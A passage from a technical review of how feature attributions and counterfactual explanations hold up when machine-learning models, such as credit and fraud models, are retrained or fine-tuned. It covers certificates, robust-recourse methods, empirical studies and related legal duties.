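Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Change in Models and Data with Global Feature Importance and Effects*, update importance scores for the whole model instead of checking individual attributions. In an earlier paper (2022), they had argued for explaining the change in a model rather than each new version separately. Their newer method updates each feature's importance with every observation:

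φₜ = (1 − α) φₜ₋₁ + α λₜ

Here λₜ is an estimate of the feature's importance from the latest observation, and α sets how quickly the score adapts. Suppose an update reduces a feature's importance from 2 to 1. With α = 0.001, the score takes about 2,300 observations to fall to 1.1. With α = 0.01, it takes about 230, but random variation in the score is roughly three times as large. Until it adapts, the score combines the feature's importance in the old model and the new one.

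Two of the measures they adapt are based on the model's error. Permutation importance is the increase in error after shuffling a feature's values. SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) uses the Shapley formula to divide the model's total reduction in error among the features. These measures can detect concept drift that ordinary attributions miss, but they need the true outcomes.

For example, suppose the lender keeps the model 2x₁ + x₂ but the true risk changes to x₁ + 2x₂. If the two inputs are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the SAGE values for squared error go from (4, 1) to (0, 3), so the first feature no longer reduces the error.

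Jagtani, Ropinski and Kasneci (2026), in *Explainable Federated Learning*, use SAGE in federated learning, where several organizations train a shared model without pooling their data. They detect drift from changes in the losses and SAGE values that each organization contributes. On six synthetic and real-world datasets, the method detected drift with an average delay of 1.9 training rounds and an average F1 score of 0.97. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and 0.97 requires a precision of at least 94%.

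That is far better than Meta's experience with continuous alerts, but the two results aren't comparable because precision depends on how often drift occurs. The same detector would have lower precision in a system that rarely drifts. A trial in a working system that recorded every alert and its cause would show how much lower.

### Legal duties after an update

The EU's AI Act and US credit rules both affect what a lender must do after an update, but neither limits how much explanations may change. Article 11 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring, to keep their technical documentation up to date. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, it exempts changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment. Article 86 gives people affected by certain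 decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In the US, Regulation B requires lenders to give specific principal reasons for refusing credit. Under its official commentary, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender should therefore take its reasons from the version of the model that made the decision. The commentary allows several ways of choosing the reasons, including comparing the applicant with all applicants or with those who only just passed. The stated reasons for a refusal can depend on which of these reference populations the lender uses, even if the model hasn't changed.

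## Formal certificates and the model changes they cover

A formal certificate is a proof about an explanation that holds for every member of a stated set. The set may contain inputs close to one case, parameter values close to those of one model, or functions whose outputs are close to those of one function. A certificate for a set of inputs gives no information about the next version of a model. A lender that explains a refusal today doesn't know what its next model will be, so it would need a certificate for a set of parameter values or functions, which can cover models nobody has trained yet. Past updates show only how far explanations have tended to move.

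### Inputs, functions and parameters

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) bounds how much a variant of Integrated Gradients can change when the input changes slightly and the model stays fixed. Such a bound implies little about what happens when the model is updated. For example, the lender's model, 2x₁ + x₂, has an input gradient of (2, 1) for every applicant, so a certificate could guarantee that the gradient is the same for every possible input. But if an update swaps the weights, the gradient becomes (1, 2) for every applicant.

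The 2ε bound on Shapley values is a certificate that holds for a set of functions. Lin and colleagues also bound the change in attributions when the input and the model change together, as when an applicant acts on an explanation and reapplies after an update. But these bounds require the new model's outputs to stay close to the old one's on every input the explainer evaluates, and nobody can test that before the new model exists.

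The simplest certificate for a set of parameters is for a linear model. Suppose the model's weights are 0.50, 0.42 and 0.10, and the explanation is the input gradient, so the scores are the weights. If each weight can change by up to 0.03, the first can't fall below 0.47 and the second can't rise above 0.45, so every model in the set has the same top feature. In general, to guarantee that two features keep their order, the gap between their weights must be more than twice the permitted change. Here the gap is 0.08 and twice the permitted change is 0.06.

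Suppose the update moves at least one weight by 0.05. The new model is outside the set, so the certificate doesn't apply, but the order may still be the same. If only one weight moved, the first feature still ranks first, because 0.05 is less than the gap of 0.08. If the first weight fell by 0.05 and the second rose by 0.05, they are now 0.45 and 0.47, and the order has reversed. Someone has to check the new weights to find out which happened.

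### Certifying a network's gradient

In a neural network, each input's slope depends on many weights at once, so its exact range is hard to find. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, compute a range that is guaranteed to be wide enough. Their explanation is the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs, and their set lets each weight W lie anywhere between W − γ|W| and W + γ|W|. The method has four steps:

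1. Replace every weight with its interval.
2. Run the forward pass with intervals, which gives a lower and an upper limit for every neuron.
3. Use these limits to bound the slope of each activation function, then run the backward pass with intervals. This gives a lower and an upper limit for each feature's score.
4. Find the worst explanation within those limits and check whether it is still acceptable.

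Both passes multiply one interval by another. If a weight is within *a* of *A* and a neuron's value is within *b* of *B*, their product is within |*A*|*b* + *a*|*B*| + *ab* of *AB*. Adding up the bounds on these products bounds each neuron in the next layer.

A network with a single neuron, f = w₂ × max(0, w₁x + b), shows why the forward pass matters. Take x = 1, w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1 and b = −1, and let every parameter vary by 2.5%. Then w₁x + b lies between 0.925 and 1.075, so the neuron is always on, and the slope w₁w₂ lies between 1.90 and 2.10. If b is −1.95 instead, w₁x + b lies between about −0.05 and 0.15. The neuron is off in some models in the set, which have a slope of 0, and on in the rest, which have a slope between 1.90 and 2.10. The interval method can only return one range that covers both cases, from 0 to 2.10.

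Larger networks can have many such neurons, and the uncertainty builds up from layer to layer. The computed range always contains the true one but can be much wider, so a failure to certify an explanation doesn't show that it is fragile. But the calculation takes only about as long as four forward passes. To get narrower ranges, Wicker and colleagues also add the total width of the intervals to the training loss, which pushes the network to behave more linearly around each input.

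The method was tested on six datasets. The Adult and German Credit tests used networks with two layers of 256 neurons, and an attack counted as successful if a small change to a person's features brought gender into the top five. The MNIST tests also changed the inputs, using a similar network and a small convolutional one. The tests of weight changes used medical images of 28 × 28 pixels and a convolutional network trained for γ = 0.01 and tested at γ = 0.025.

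On the medical images, only networks trained with the extra term received useful certificates. A normally trained network for chest X-rays resisted the attacks Wicker and colleagues tried, but they couldn't certify it. The extra term reduced accuracy by 3% on the X-rays, 5% on images of skin conditions and 20% on images of blood cells. With the extra term, the share of blood cell images certified against input changes rose from 0% to 73%.

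These certificates guarantee less about ordinary updates than they seem to. On the medical images, each one rules out 20 specific outcomes, in which an attacker makes the explanation highlight a small square near a corner. An ordinary update isn't aimed at any of these outcomes, and it could move the explanation to the wrong part of a lung without resembling any of them. On MNIST, Wicker and colleagues limited the explanation's movement in every direction, but their threshold was so lenient that a gradient with all its signs reversed could pass. The same intervals could certify the order of two features, as in the linear case, but only if the features' intervals don't overlap.

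The set also allows each weight to move only in proportion to its size. When γ = 0.025, a weight of 2 can move by up to 0.05, but a weight of zero can't move at all. If an update makes a linear model start using a feature it used to ignore, the new model is outside the set, however small the new weight is.

The method also can't handle pooling or batch normalization, which are common in image networks, and its bounds are too loose to be useful for a network as large as VGG16. Transformers don't meet its assumptions either, because their attention layers multiply activations by each other.

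No certificate from 2025 or 2026 appears to bound how far feature attributions can move when a developer fine-tunes a model. The closest work, *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026), concerns a model's internal components, not its input features. It shows that scores estimating each component's causal effect at one checkpoint can't in general replace the scores at another. They could do so only if differences in activations changed exactly linearly with the parameters.

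### Guarantees for counterfactual explanations

Researchers have done much more to guarantee that counterfactual explanations stay valid when models change. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, list 18 methods for making counterfactuals robust to model changes. Ten offer no guarantee, four offer a probabilistic one, and four guarantee robustness with certainty, though one of these does so only for linear models.

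The table compares four approaches. The interval abstractions come from *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), by the same group. VeriTraCER, a training method, comes from *Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift* (Meyer, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The stability score comes from *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (Hamman, Noorani and colleagues, 2023), and BetaRCE from *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on Their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024).

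| Method | Future models covered | Guarantee | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval abstractions | All models with every parameter within δ of its old value | Certain | The update keeps the architecture and stays within δ |
| VeriTraCER | The same, if they also make the same decision about the original application | Certain | Fine-tuning stays within δ |
| Stability score | Models with any parameters, if their outputs average out to the old model's | Probabilistic | Each new model's outputs near the counterfactual are close to the old ones on average |
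| BetaRCE | A distribution of retrained models that the user defines | Probabilistic | The next version comes from that distribution |

**Interval abstractions.** The lender's applicant has values (2, 2) and a risk score of 6, and needs a score below 5. Under the old model, 2x₁ + x₂, lowering x₁ to just below 1.5 is enough. If each weight may move by 0.1, the worst case is 2.1x₁ + 1.1x₂, and x₁ has to fall below 1.33. The applicant therefore has to reduce x₁ by a third more for the advice to be guaranteed. The guarantee covers any new weights within these limits, even ones chosen to defeat the advice.

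For networks, Jiang and colleagues find the worst case with mixed-integer linear programming, an optimization method that can become very slow as networks grow. Their networks had two hidden layers of 6 to 20 neurons. *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) proves that computing this kind of robustness exactly is NP-complete, which in practice rules out an exact method that scales to large networks, and proposes a probabilistic estimate instead.

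**VeriTraCER** trains the model and the counterfactual generator together so that more counterfactuals can be certified. It ignores changed models that reverse the original decision, which makes certification easier. In an example from the paper, the model is x₁ − x₂ − 2, each parameter may move by up to 2, and a person at (4, 1) gets a positive result but wants a negative one. The counterfactual is (−4, −1). The changed model −x₁ − 3x₂ is within the limits and gives the counterfactual a score of 7, which is positive, so the counterfactual fails under this model. But VeriTraCER ignores the model because it gives the original input a score of −7, which reverses the original decision.

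The model is excluded on the reasoning that nobody needs a counterfactual once the decision has changed in their favour, but this overlooks people who have already acted on the advice. Under the excluded model, someone who moved to (−4, −1) gets the unwanted result, when they would have got the result they wanted by not moving.

VeriTraCER certified 70% of counterfactuals on the HELOC loan data, 81% on Taiwanese credit data and 97% on student data. ROAR and SNS, two methods that aim for robustness without a proof, had none certified on any dataset, although their counterfactuals often remained valid after retraining. Like the failed certificates for gradients, these results are only weak evidence that the counterfactuals are bad. The percentages also depend on the limits that Meyer, Zhang and colleagues chose for each layer.

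Hamman and colleagues object to limiting how much a network's parameters change, because the parameters can change a lot while predictions on real data barely change. They define a "naturally-occurring model change" by three conditions. First, at any input, the outputs of the possible new models average to the old model's output. Second, a constant γ limits how steeply any of these models' outputs can change. Third, on realistic inputs, the outputs vary little from one new model to another.

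They score a counterfactual x by drawing k points xᵢ around it from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

R = (1/k) Σ [m(xᵢ) − γ‖x − xᵢ‖]

where m is the old model's probability of approval. For a new model M, they prove that

P(M(x) ≥ R − ε) ≥ 1 − exp(−kε² / (8(γ + γₘ)²σ²))

where γₘ is the limit on the old model's steepness. With k = 1,000, σ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and both limits equal to 1, the probability is at least 99.96%. If R is 0.55 or more, the new model would then approve the applicant with at least that probability.

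But the theorem's guarantee depends mostly on a further condition, that every possible new model's average output around the counterfactual is within ε/2 of the old model's. The proof takes one new model at a time, so the 99.96% probability concerns only whether the 1,000 sampled points are representative. It isn't the probability that the next model will be close to the old one, because the theorem assumes this.

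A high enough score can also be very hard to reach. With 20 features and the same settings, the sampled points are on average about 0.44 away from the counterfactual. For R to reach 0.55, the old model's probability of approval would have to average 0.99 across those points. In their experiments, Hamman and colleagues replace γ‖x − xᵢ‖ with |m(x) − m(xᵢ)|, which needs only the old model. They acknowledge that this version doesn't have the same guarantee.

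They also prove that a targeted change to the model can invalidate any counterfactual, because someone can always build a model that agrees with the old one almost everywhere but makes the opposite decision at that point.

BetaRCE, a method by Stępka and colleagues, lets the user define which changes to expect, such as new seeds, resampled training data or a different number of layers. The user then trains a sample of models with such changes and counts how many accept the counterfactual. The method needs no access to model parameters, so it works for any type of model. With 32 sampled models, an uninformative (Jeffreys) prior and 95% confidence, a counterfactual that all 32 accept has at least a 94% probability of remaining valid after another such change. If one model rejects it, the figure falls to 88%, so a user who asks for 90% needs all 32 to agree.

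This calculation assumes that the user chose the counterfactual before seeing the 32 models' decisions. But BetaRCE tries many candidates near the original counterfactual until one passes, so some may pass by luck. A candidate with a true survival probability of 85% would pass all 32 models about once in 180 tries. This may partly explain why, in one test on HELOC, counterfactuals with a target of 90% survived only 88% of the time. Checking the final choice on 32 new models would remove the problem.

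An update gives every applicant the same new model, so their guarantees can all fail at once. If a lender gives 1,000 applicants a 90% guarantee, it could see no failures after nine updates and 1,000 after the tenth, rather than about 100 after each.

*Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) presents a more recent method that avoids training a separate sample of models. It uses a Bayesian posterior, a distribution over models that fit the existing data, and requires a high average probability of the desired outcome with low variance between models. If the average is 0.95 and the variance is at most 0.01, Cantelli's inequality implies that no more than 4.7% of the models assign that outcome a probability below one half. But the posterior describes uncertainty given the existing data, and an update usually brings new data.

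### Valid advice and ranked features

All these guarantees cover the decision at one input but not the ranking of features, which can reverse while the advice stays valid. Suppose the lender advises the applicant to bring both values down to the average, (1, 1). The score is then 3 under both the old model and the one with swapped weights, so the advice holds. But the Shapley values of the original application change from (2, 1) to (1, 2), so the main reason for the refusal changes from income to the credit record.

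The advice can also fail while the ranking stays the same. If the applicant lowers x₁ to 1.4, the score under the old model is 4.8, low enough for approval. Under the new model, 2.1x₁ + 1.1x₂, the score is 5.14 and the lender refuses the loan again. The Shapley values of the original application change only from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1.1), so income still ranks first.

A valid counterfactual may also no longer be the easiest way to get approved. After the weights swap, improving the credit record lowers the score twice as fast as improving income by the same amount.

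Validity is also easier to prove because it requires a bound on only one output at one input, which the forward pass alone can provide. To certify a ranking, researchers need bounds on every feature's score that are narrow enough not to overlap. This is probably one reason guarantees for counterfactuals have developed faster.

### When a certificate carries over

Once the new model exists, a lender can check whether it falls inside the set by comparing its parameters with the old model's. If every change is within the limit, all the old certificates still hold, and the lender doesn't need to recompute the explanations. The comparison has to start from the version that the lender certified, because ten updates that each move a weight by 0.01 can move it by 0.1 in total.

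For incremental retraining, a form of fine-tuning, Jiang and colleagues suggest estimating δ from trial updates. In their small networks, the largest change in any parameter reached up to about 0.3 as they retrained on more of the new data, whereas the set that Wicker and colleagues tested lets a weight of 1 move by only 0.025. Jiang and colleagues also set δ to an average over five retrained models, so some updates of the same kind would fall outside the set. A lender would do better to choose a value above the largest change it has seen, or to treat δ as a limit and reject any update that exceeds it.

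Full retraining can move the parameters arbitrarily far. As noted earlier, even swapping two neurons does so without changing the function. For full retraining, Jiang and colleagues tune δ by increasing it until every counterfactual in a validation set works under ten retrained models. This may be a sensible way to choose cautious advice, but the evidence then comes from tests on those ten models, because the proof doesn't cover models whose parameters move farther than δ allows.

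A set of models defined by their performance could in principle include retrained models. *ElliCE* (2026) searches for counterfactuals that are valid for every model in an ellipsoid that approximates the Rashomon set, which contains all models nearly as accurate as the best one. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that the Rashomon set is stable when the data change slightly.

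If the loss on each row is between 0 and 1 and the lender replaces K of its n rows, no model's average loss changes by more than K/n, and neither does the lowest achievable loss. A model within θ of the best on the new data is therefore within θ + 2K/n of the best on the old data. If the lender replaces 2% of its rows, a certificate for all models within 0.05 of the best on the old data would cover any new model within 0.01 of the best on the new data. However, models that differ by 0.05 in loss may treat many applicants differently, so few counterfactuals may be valid for all of them. An ellipsoid around one model may also exclude a network that retraining has moved far from that model.

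If the new model is outside the set the certificate covers, the lender needs to check the explanation again. The lender can check a counterfactual by running the suggested values through the new model once, and an attribution by recomputing the scores with the same background data. Both checks take little computation and give a definite answer about the new model, but they come too late for an applicant who has already spent a year following the old advice.

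## Tests of old explanations on updated models

Two studies from autumn 2026 each tested explanations of one model on later versions that no certificate covered. One tested attributions from a fraud detector, and the other tested counterfactual advice on thousands of changed models.

### Old attributions on a retrained fraud detector

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Samuel Ozechi used IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of about 590,000 transactions. Ozechi trained the original model on the earliest 60% and divided the rest into four consecutive windows of 59,054 transactions each. The model was an Isolation Forest, which looks for unusual transactions without using the fraud labels. Each of its trees repeatedly splits the data on a random feature at a random value. An unusual transaction tends to end up alone after only a few splits, so the fewer splits a transaction takes on average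 across the trees, the higher its anomaly score.

The explainer, ExIFFI, follows a transaction down each tree and, at every split, gives credit to the feature used. The credit is the number of training points before the split divided by the number that remain with the transaction afterwards. A split that leaves 10 of 100 points with the transaction gives a credit of 10, and one that leaves 90 gives about 1.1.

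To test an explanation, Ozechi replaced the five highest-scoring features with their medians from the training period and measured the relative change in the anomaly score. The lender's model illustrates this test with one feature. The old attribution, (2, 1), ranks income first. After the weights swap, moving income to its average lowers the applicant's score from 6 to 5. A fresh attribution ranks the credit record first, and moving that to its average lowers the score from 6 to 4, so the old explanation has half the effect of the fresh one.

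The table gives the average change in the updated detectors' scores:

| Window | Fresh explanation | Old explanation | Random features | Old ÷ fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 2.7% | 0.19% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.19% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.19% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.21% | 0.72 |

Old explanations had 72% to 77% of the effect of fresh ones and 14 to 16 times the effect of five random features. The gap didn't widen over time. Ozechi concludes that old explanations remain informative, but that teams should regenerate them after every update if they need an accurate account of the current model.

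Randomly chosen features are a weak comparison, because a few of the detector's 376 features may matter for almost every transaction. An old explanation could beat a random list just by including those few. Testing each transaction with another transaction's old explanation would show how much of the effect is specific to the individual transaction.

The more serious gap is the lack of a control for seed variation. A fresh explanation has an advantage because it picks out features that happened to produce useful splits in the forest being tested. A second forest trained on the same data would have different random splits, so it would probably also respond more to its own explanations. *Interpretable Anomaly Detection with DIFFI* (Carletti, Terzi and Susto, 2020), which describes an earlier explainer for Isolation Forests, dealt with this randomness in its feature rankings for a whole dataset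 by training five forests on the same data with different seeds and combining the rankings. The same approach would work here. If old explanations had about 75% of the fresh effect on a forest that differed only in its seed, the new data would not be responsible for the drop.

This explanation is plausible because the gap stayed steady. The updated detectors in this test were trained on all the data up to each window, although the paper's methods section describes only detectors trained on single windows. If the accumulated data include the original training period, the share of training data from that period falls from 86% in the first window to 60% in the fourth. If new data caused the gap, it should have grown as that share fell, whereas a gap caused by random splits would stay about the same.

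The test also does not account for the order or signs of the five features. If the lender replaced both of its features instead of one, the old and fresh explanations would have identical effects, even though the ranking had reversed. An average of 75% could mean that every explanation lost a quarter of its effect or that a quarter of them became useless, and the difference would matter to an applicant.

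### Whether a fixed model's explanations decay

Ozechi also kept the original detector fixed and computed new explanations for each window. The average effect of the top five features fell from 3.49% to 3.17%, a relative drop of 9.1%, which the paper presents as a loss of fidelity under drift.

This measure can fall even if every explanation is accurate. Under the lender's old model, an applicant at (2, 2) has a score of 6 and an attribution of (2, 1), and moving the top feature to its average lowers the score by a third. An applicant at (1.75, 2.5) also has a score of 6, but the attribution is (1.5, 1.5), and moving either feature to its average lowers the score by only a quarter. Both attributions are exactly right, but the second applicant's risk has two equal causes. Something similar seems to have happened in the fraud data, where the top five features' share of the total attribution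 fell from 0.18 to 0.17.

The detector trained only on the fourth window scored lowest on that window, at 2.89%, compared with 3.06% on the first. If explanations decayed as data diverged from a detector's training data, this one should have scored highest on the fourth window. The decline therefore seems to come more from the later transactions than from ageing explanations. Dividing each effect by the largest effect that any five features could produce would help to distinguish these two causes.

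Detection worsened along with fidelity. The fixed detector's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20, and the area under its precision-recall curve fell by 46%. Both drops are much larger than the 9.1% drop in fidelity, so a team that tracked detection would have had plenty of warning. Ozechi acknowledges in the discussion that detection and fidelity fell together, but still concludes that detection metrics don't reveal a loss of fidelity.

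Ozechi describes the dataset as having covariate shift without concept drift. The evidence against concept drift is two tests with no significant result. A supervised classifier trained on the old data did not do significantly worse on the new windows, and knowing the fraud labels didn't help a classifier tell new transactions from old ones. But fewer than 5% of transactions are fraudulent, so the labels could do little to help the second classifier on most rows even if the nature of fraud had changed. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, independently screened the same dataset and found that 190 of 428 features had shifted by the midpoint with no consistent loss of performance, which supports Ozechi's description but doesn't prove it.

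For the attribution results, the question hardly matters, because an Isolation Forest never uses the labels.

The figure of about 75% comes from one dataset, one type of detector and one explainer, and another explainer could give a very different result. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) reports results for a simpler method that also follows paths through an Isolation Forest. On synthetic data with known causes, that method's AUC for ranking the responsible features was 0.50, the same as a random order.

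### Old advice on changed models

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, ran a much broader test for counterfactual explanations. They trained five small neural networks on each of four datasets: Breast Cancer, Diabetes, Wine Quality and the HELOC loan data. From each network they made 25 changed versions for each of eight kinds of change, or 1,000 changed models per dataset. They generated counterfactual explanations for people or samples with an unfavourable prediction, using six methods designed for robustness and two simple baselines, and tested the same explanations on every changed model.

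| Change to the model | Test predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| Resampling the training data (bootstrap) | 4.92% |
| New architecture | 4.69% |
| New random starting weights | 4.57% |
| Flipping 1% to 10% of training labels | 3.69% |
| New training settings | 3.10% |
| Adding data | 2.18% |
| Deleting 1% to 10% of the data | 1.87% |
| Bounded random changes to parameters | 0.95% |

The bounded changes, which resemble those that most parameter certificates cover, altered the fewest predictions. New starting weights altered twice as many predictions as adding data did. Every other kind of change kept the original seed, which provides a control that the fraud study lacks and shows that changing the seed alone can have a large effect on predictions.

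Kostrzewa and Zięba report four quantities for each method. Coverage is the share of requests for which the method returns any advice. Base validity is the share of that advice that works on the original model, and empirical robustness is how often the valid advice also works on changed models. End-to-end robustness is the product of these three. Reporting only empirical robustness can be very misleading. ROAR-LIME had an empirical robustness of 93.1% on Wine Quality, but only 72.8% of its advice worked on the original model, so its end-to-end robustness was 67.8%.

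The fourth quantity is the distance a person would have to move to follow the advice. It is the average change across the features, with each change divided by that feature's typical deviation from its median. The table gives end-to-end robustness across all eight kinds of change, with the distance in brackets.

| Method | Breast Cancer | HELOC |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter (baseline) | 67.8% (1.16) | 52.0% (0.44) |
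| Nearest neighbour (baseline) | 94.8% (1.55) | 83.1% (0.86) |
| APΔS | 53.1% (0.69) | 93.8% (0.36) |
| RBR | 77.1% (1.10) | 65.2% (0.49) |
| ROAR-LIME | 94.6% (1.23) | 86.2% (0.48) |
| BetaRCE | 97.0% (1.86) | 97.7% (0.92) |
| RNCE | 98.5% (1.57) | 99.2% (0.95) |
| RobX, balanced | 99.9% (1.92) | 100.0% (0.96) |
| RobX, strict | 100.0% (2.62) | 100.0% (1.37) |

The Wachter method searches for a small change that reverses the decision and is not designed to be robust. On HELOC, its advice failed on almost half of the changed models, even though these models typically altered less than 5% of predictions. It failed this often because minimal advice places people just across the decision boundary, where models disagree most. The lender's applicant who lowers x₁ to just below 1.5 is in that position.

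### Certificates outside their stated limits

A certificate for one kind of model change may offer little assurance under other kinds. On the Breast Cancer dataset, advice from APΔS, the probabilistic method from Marzari and colleagues, held in 94% of cases under bounded parameter changes, but in only 16% with a new architecture and 11% with new starting weights.

How Kostrzewa and Zięba set the permitted parameter change probably explains much of this. They used the largest movement in ten small trial updates. On Breast Cancer, each trial used 57 rows in batches of eight, which takes only eight steps. The optimizer moves a parameter by at most about 0.001 per step, and the limit was about 0.0075. On HELOC, the trials had over 100 steps and the limit was about 0.05. APΔS therefore allowed for larger changes on HELOC, where its advice was far more robust.

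A larger limit doesn't solve the problem. When Kostrzewa and Zięba based the limit on networks retrained from new starting weights, it rose to between 0.62 and 0.71 on the Breast Cancer dataset. With that limit, APΔS found no advice in any of 15 attempts, so it couldn't produce a certificate for full retraining, though one may exist in principle.

RNCE, which uses the interval certificates from Jiang and colleagues, had an even smaller limit of 0.005. Yet its advice held in at least 95% of cases for every kind of change on every dataset. The proof does not guarantee this, and another retraining procedure could break much of the same advice without contradicting the proof.

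RNCE probably succeeds because it draws its advice from favourable training cases that pass the interval test, and real cases often lie well inside the favourable region. The nearest-neighbour baseline, which also uses training cases but has no such test, was almost as robust on Breast Cancer but 12 to 17 points less robust on the other datasets. The interval test therefore seems to be a good way to choose cautious advice, even for changes it doesn't certify.

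BetaRCE, the method from Stępka and colleagues, had a target of 90% and stayed above 91% for every dataset and kind of change, including changes unlike the resampled models it used to choose its advice. RobX, which moves advice towards stable training points, never fell below 99.4%.

Applicants must make larger changes to follow this more robust advice, even if the model never changes. On HELOC, BetaRCE's advice was about twice as far from the applicant's original profile as Wachter's. The strict version of RobX required over 40% more change than the balanced version, with no measurable gain in robustness. But distance alone doesn't guarantee robustness, since APΔS gave the shortest advice on HELOC and was still more robust than the nearest-neighbour baseline.

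These figures are probably optimistic for a lender that retrains after a year. Every changed model was trained on the same dataset as the original, and the added rows came from the same random split, so none of the eight changes involves a shift in the population. The datasets contain only numeric features, and the methods could give advice that nobody can follow, such as becoming younger.

Advice can also fail when the model stays fixed. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, simulated people whose circumstances follow a trend while they act on advice. Even advice designed to be robust failed more often as the trend grew stronger. For example, the lender's applicant may lower x₁ to 1.4 as planned, while x₂ worsens from 2 to 2.3. The score is then 5.1, so the lender refuses the loan, although the advice was correct when the applicant received it.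 De Toni and colleagues' method accounts for trends but needs a model that can predict them.

### What "still holds" means in each study

The 72% to 77% for old attributions and the 95% for RNCE measure different things. Ozechi measured how strongly the five features from an old explanation affect a score, relative to the five from a fresh explanation. Kostrzewa and Zięba measured how often a complete set of changes produces the desired decision. A set of changes can lose most of its safety margin and still count as valid, but an attribution's score falls as soon as another feature has a slightly larger effect than one of its five.

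Advice to a loan applicant can stay valid even when the lender's reasons change. That is enough for the applicant, but an analyst who uses an attribution to understand the current model needs it to reflect the current reasons.

### Why fine-tuned language models remain an open case

Both studies used tabular models, which avoid the problem of choosing an output to explain. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (2024) reports that language models fine-tuned from the same base with different seeds can perform equally well and still make conflicting predictions for the same input, so fine-tuning may not preserve explanations better than retraining does.

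The closest direct evidence concerns kinds of explanation other than feature attribution. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect harmful requests in four base models. Tsatsos then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each base model, a chat model and a model trained on another model's written reasoning. On the main test set, the probes' AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

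The internal direction that separates harmful from safe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the size of the rotation didn't predict the change in accuracy. This is a good reason to test an old tool on the new model instead of judging it by how much the model has changed. An unchanged AUC isn't enough to show that the tool still works. At their default threshold, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous in the base models, and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models. Tsatsos recommends recalibrating the threshold on each new dataset, and given these figures, it seems worth doing for each new model too.

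Text counterfactuals can also carry over between models. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) used a language model to edit texts until BERT, a text classifier, changed its label, and then tried the same edits on RoBERTa, another classifier. With the largest editing model and written feedback, the success rate for film reviews was 99.6% on BERT and 94.2% on RoBERTa. For news topics, it was 90.0% on BERT and 78.2% on RoBERTa. Any accurate classifier should label a review as positive if it has been rewritten to be positive, so these results may show that both models are good at the task rather than that they use the same words.

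The same doubt applies to written reasoning. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that a Llama model's reasoning made a judge 24.0 points better at predicting that model's own answers and, on average, 18.2 points better at predicting other models' answers. Much of the gain for other models probably came from information about the task itself.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) removes one segment of a prompt at a time and measures how much two language models agree on which segments matter. Across ten pairs of models, about a quarter of the agreement was not specific to the answer, because it also appeared with random directions in the models' internal activations. Any test of old attributions on a new model needs a similar control.

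A version of the fraud test for language models would delete the words that the old attribution ranks highest and measure the change in the new model's log-probability for a fixed response. It would compare this change with those from deleting the words ranked highest by an attribution computed on the new model, random words, and the words ranked highest for a model fine-tuned on the same data with another seed.

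### Regenerating, rechecking or reusing an explanation

Whether to update an explanation depends on what it is for. An explanation of a past decision doesn't need updating, because the model that made the decision hasn't changed. A lender, for example, should store the explanation with the model version, the input and the background data in case the customer later complains.

The lender should regenerate the explanation for a decision by the new model. The fraud results suggest that an old attribution would usually include relevant features but miss some of the most important ones. Reusing it also saves little when the lender needs only one explanation per refusal.

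Advice that people are still acting on needs rechecking, ideally before the new model goes into use. The lender can run all such advice through the candidate model. If 50 out of 1,000 pieces would now fail, the lender can warn those applicants, promise to honour the old advice, or choose a different update. Retraining from the same starting weights may reduce failures. Because applicants' circumstances also change, the lender should repeat the check with their current data and give the advice an expiry date.

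Rules need a slightly different check because they can remain partly true. *ReasonX* (2026) trains one decision tree on each half of an income dataset, to imitate a model before and after retraining, and computes where the two trees' explanations overlap. Some of the old rules for reversing a decision no longer held in full. A person could still rely on the overlap under both trees.

Reuse makes more sense when a system needs explanations constantly and an occasional error does little harm. *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems* (2026) sets four conditions for reusing a stored explanation: the new input is similar, the prediction is the same, the explanation belongs to the current model version or someone has confirmed it still holds, and its fidelity exceeds a threshold. The fidelity check is essential after an update, because the lender's weight swap meets the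 first two conditions and still makes the old attribution wrong.

A quick way to screen for this is to move the old top feature to its average and check whether the effect on the score has changed. In the lender's case, the effect falls from 2 to 1. The screen takes two evaluations of the new model, whereas Kernel SHAP with 1,024 feature sets and 100 background rows takes about 100,000. But the screen tests only old top features, so it can't detect a feature that has newly become important. A team that reuses explanations should therefore also regenerate a random sample after each update and count how often moving the old top feature has less than, say, half the effect of moving the new one.

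Stored explanations can also go out of date between model updates, as the inputs change. *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (2026) describes a monitor for data centres that decides when to refresh a stored explanation instead of recomputing it at every step. The monitor includes safeguards against staleness, because a slowly developing fault or a newly affected sensor can make the stored explanation wrong. A maximum age is a simple safeguard that still works when the signal that should trigger a refresh fails.
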